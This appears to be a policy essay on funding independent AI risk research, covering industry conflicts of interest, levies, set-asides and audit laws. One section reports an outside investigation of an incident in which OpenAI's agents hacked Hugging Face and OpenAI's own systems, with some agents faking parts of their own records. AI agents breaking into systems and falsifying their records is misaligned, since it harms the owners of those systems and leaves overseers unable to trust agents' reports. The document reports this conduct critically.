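Diels and colleagues studied 94 articles on the health risks and nutritional value of genetically modified food. All 41 articles with an industry author reached favourable conclusions, compared with 39 of the 51 others that reached a clear conclusion either way. But funding alone made no significant difference. Conclusions were favourable in 5 of the 6 articles with a financial conflict of interest and in 29 of the 37 without one.

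Six articles are far too few to show that funding has no effect. More than half of the 94 did not declare their funding, and articles with industry authors were especially likely to leave it out. Both studies found that company ties are associated with favourable results, but only Guillemaud and colleagues had enough articles to conclude much more. Neither study shows which side was right. The publicly funded German field trials described earlier also found that Bt maize did little harm.

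### What carries over to AI

Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on AI, with company-funded and independent teams evaluating the same models. Studies of AI research have mostly measured how common company ties are, which papers get attention and which topics researchers choose.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. Companies funded about 10% of those published from 2018 to 2022. Of the company-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of papers that declared no funding. Companies may choose stronger researchers, so this doesn't prove that their funding caused the extra citations. Either way, their choice of topics has more influence than their share of papers suggests.

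The most detailed recent evidence on how company ties relate to the topics researchers study comes from social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49% had an author who had recently received funding from, collaborated with or worked for a company. Three of the four companies involved, Google, Meta and Microsoft, also develop AI. Only 20% of the papers revealed a tie to readers. Company ties were especially common in research on why people share false news, and rare in research on how the platforms themselves shape what happens on them.

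A company can produce this pattern without asking anyone to change a result, by continuing to support researchers who already prefer questions that suit it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 10% of the authors received 79% of the support. They couldn't tell whether companies had changed researchers' interests or had picked people whose interests already suited them, but the public learns less about the platforms either way.

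AI research shows a similar split, but academics also neglect some problems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that only academics still study ethics and bias. But high-stakes problems in actual use, such as errors in medical advice or chatbots' power to persuade people, appeared in just 6% of academic papers and 4% of company papers. Academics probably study these problems so little partly because companies hold the records of how people use their products. A grant to study real conversations achieves little unless the researcher can get access to them.

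Companies can also influence researchers they don't pay. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) argues that universities are vulnerable because language researchers need companies' data and computing power. Disclosure rules help only if people follow them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a prominent article on AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had not disclosed their ties to for-profit companies.

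The 1.27 ratio from medicine shouldn't be applied to AI. A drug trial normally follows a fixed plan, while someone testing an AI model can decide along the way which prompts to try and when to stop looking for a dangerous ability. This leaves more room for a sponsor's preferences to affect the result. The direction of the bias is also harder to predict, because an alarming result can help an AI company by impressing investors or by supporting rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But in AI research, as in medicine, good methods don't cancel out the effect of letting an interested party choose the questions.

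### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two were from METR, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail, so readers can check them against the three conditions for independence: funding, access and freedom to publish.

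The investigators came close to meeting the condition on funding. They took no payment from OpenAI, though it gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. Redwood was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan. Philanthropy can therefore supply this part of independence without public money.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spoke in some depth with nine researchers, and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. However, they could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had blocked even its own researchers from using it.

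OpenAI also limited the questions. The two sides agreed on seven, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigation did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. It also left out the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication. The two reports came out on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

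The evaluators' freedom to publish was also limited. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the work, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text points out. But METR also admits that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but its admission is better evidence of pressure on evaluators than any critic's suspicion, because it comes from the evaluators themselves.

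Some readers concluded that the work wasn't independent. One of them, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, argued that laws should force companies to accept outside investigators after serious incidents, on the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The criticism of the terms is fair, but the report still disclosed damaging findings. About 700 agents had joined the attack, and some had learned to fake parts of their own records.

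A public grant would have replaced OpenAI's $400,000 of computing, but it would not have removed OpenAI's control over questions and publication. Other measures would address that control. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes contracts, agreed before the work begins, that guarantee evaluators the same access as a developer's senior staff. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a legal right to publish critical findings among the possible remedies. A company with something to hide can refuse to sign a contract, so only a law would secure these rights in that case.

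### Objections and replies

Governments have their own interests. They buy AI systems and want their national companies to succeed, and their priorities change, as Britain's did when it narrowed its institute's remit. Diels and colleagues accept that public agencies and campaign groups may also prefer research that serves their agendas. *Characterization of scientific studies usually cited as evidence of adverse effects*, for example, examined 35 studies often cited against genetically modified crops and could rule out a conflict of interest in only 14. Three of the studies had support from a group whose main backer also funds campaigns against modified organisms.

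Public funding is still useful because its biases differ from those of companies. If studies funded by a company, a ministry and a charity all produce the same result, a shared interest among the funders is unlikely to explain it. A government can also limit its influence by letting outside scientists choose the projects and guaranteeing in advance that grantees may publish. Neither measure stops a new government from cutting the budget, which is a reason to have several funders in several countries.

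Public grants are slow. METR agreed its terms with OpenAI on July 29 and published its report on August 26, and few ministries could have completed a call for proposals in that time. This delay is a serious weakness for research on incidents and new models. It matters much less for a four-year study of soil or groundwater, which needs steady funding more than fast funding. For urgent work, a government can employ permanent investigators or sign contracts with university teams before an incident occurs.

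Safety research can make AI more capable, as training on human feedback did, so public funding could speed up the AI race it was meant to make safer. Company funding is more likely to do this, because companies prefer research that improves their products. A public funder can reduce the risk by turning down projects that companies would gladly pay for. Surveys of laboratory accidents don't carry this risk, but new training methods need more care. Funders will inevitably make some mistakes, since nobody can fully predict how others will use a result.

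Public money may also replace private money. If a government gives a field $14 million and donors respond by moving $5 million elsewhere, the field gains only $9 million. The $5 million may still do good if the donors spend it on another neglected risk, but if a company withdrew the money and keeps it, taxpayers have subsidised the company. This problem is smallest for topics private funders already ignore. Public funding can also attract private money. Partners added £12 million to the Alignment Project after the British government launched it, though some of that might have gone to alignment research anyway.

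### Five ways to organise the money

| Design | Who chooses the research | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed grants | Outside scientists | Many different ideas | Slow, with no special access |
| Public institute | Its managers, under ministers | Permanent staff and secure buildings | Ministers can change its remit or withhold results |
| Pooled fund | A committee separate from the donors | Companies pay without picking the researchers | Donors can leave |
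| Levy on companies | A body named in law | Companies have to pay | Income depends on the industry |
| Set-aside | The agency that holds the budget | Grows with spending on the technology | The agency can relabel existing work |

Grants and institutes complement each other. An institute can test an unreleased model at short notice, and a university team with a grant can study whether the institute's tests are sound.

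Guillemaud and colleagues recommend a pooled fund for research on modified crops, with contributions from companies, governments and campaign groups. They think companies should help pay because they profit from the products and should take responsibility for the effects. An independent agency would issue calls for proposals, and a committee of scientists with as few ties as possible would choose the projects, so no researcher's next grant would depend on pleasing a particular company. AI Forge lacks this separation. According to NSF, companies sit in the forum that will identify, fund and manage its projects.

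A company can stop paying into a voluntary pool after a study it dislikes. A levy removes that option. Going by the computing figures given earlier, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. A 0.1% levy would have raised about $17 million from Anthropic alone that quarter, or almost $70 million over a year if revenue held steady. The yearly amount is about seven times the most that the US AI centre could receive for fiscal 2026.

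Britain already does something similar with gambling. In April 2025 it replaced voluntary donations from gambling companies with a compulsory levy, and a fifth of the money goes to research. A levy can still create dependence. A research body funded by a share of the industry's revenue loses money when the industry shrinks, so it might hesitate to publish a finding that would hurt sales. Parliament could reduce this dependence by paying the levy into the general budget and fixing the research grant several years ahead.

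The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, had the best-known set-aside for studying a technology's effects. When the project began in 1990, the US National Institutes of Health reserved 3% of its genome budget for ethical, legal and social questions, and Congress later required at least 5%. The money paid for research on genetic privacy and on whether insurers and employers might misuse genetic tests, years before such tests became cheap.

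The programme's main strength was its early start. Congress banned genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers in 2008, when scholars had been studying the subject for almost two decades. It is hard to know how much their work contributed, since a set-aside pays for studies but gives researchers no say over policy. Critics objected that the scholars depended on the institute running the genome project. An AI set-aside could avoid this dependence if a separate body chose the grants.

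### A 2% set-aside for AI

The US National Science Foundation spends over $700 million a year on AI. If Congress reserved 2% of this for risk research, the same minimum share that the Department of Agriculture must spend on the risks of biotechnology, that would provide $14 million a year.

| Use | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two laboratory trials, each as expensive as Active Site's | $3.8M |
| Ten environmental or social projects at $650,000 each | $6.5M |
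| Computing for five investigations as large as METR's | $2.0M |
| Urgent grants and administration | $1.7M |
| Total | $14.0M |

At the genome project's rate of 5%, the total would be $35 million. The smaller sum is less than 1% of what philanthropists expect to give to AI risk in 2026, so it would change little if the foundation spent it on topics they already support. But a few million dollars could make a large difference in accident research or groundwater studies.

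The wording of the law would matter more than the percentage. By the rough estimate given earlier, the foundation may already spend about $58 million a year on safety, four times the $14 million that a 2% target would require, so it could meet the target without funding anything new. Congress could prevent this by reserving the money for new awards on listed topics. A percentage target also wouldn't protect safety funding from cuts to the whole budget. If AI spending fell by 55%, the cut the president requested for the foundation as a whole, the $14 million would shrink to about $6 million.

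### Current laws and bills

American lawmakers have recently done more to create demand for independent evaluation than to fund independent research. Kalkar and colleagues list several measures on independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that would check whether AI systems meet set requirements.

- Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly outside audit of catastrophic risks from 2028.
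- California will certify verification organisations but does not require developers to use them.
- Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five such organisations.
- In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment of large developers every six months, by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce.

The House bill described earlier would give the US AI centre $20 million a year, the clearest sum in current proposals. That money would have to pay for all of the centre's work, including promoting American AI, so risk research could easily get less than the $14 million from a set-aside.

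Mandatory audits would give outsiders a right to examine AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that evaluators now rely on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and that companies often update their systems without letting anyone repeat the assessment. But if developers can choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors still have a reason to please them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* suggests that a regulator could keep a list of approved auditors and rotate them between companies, and that public or pooled money could pay for the work.

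Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be financially independent of the companies they check without burdening taxpayers. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations, so they have a stake in how much money the new system provides. For audits of individual companies, a levy would meet both conditions. It suits research on laboratory accidents or soil microbes less well, because no single company causes those risks and general taxation is easier to justify.
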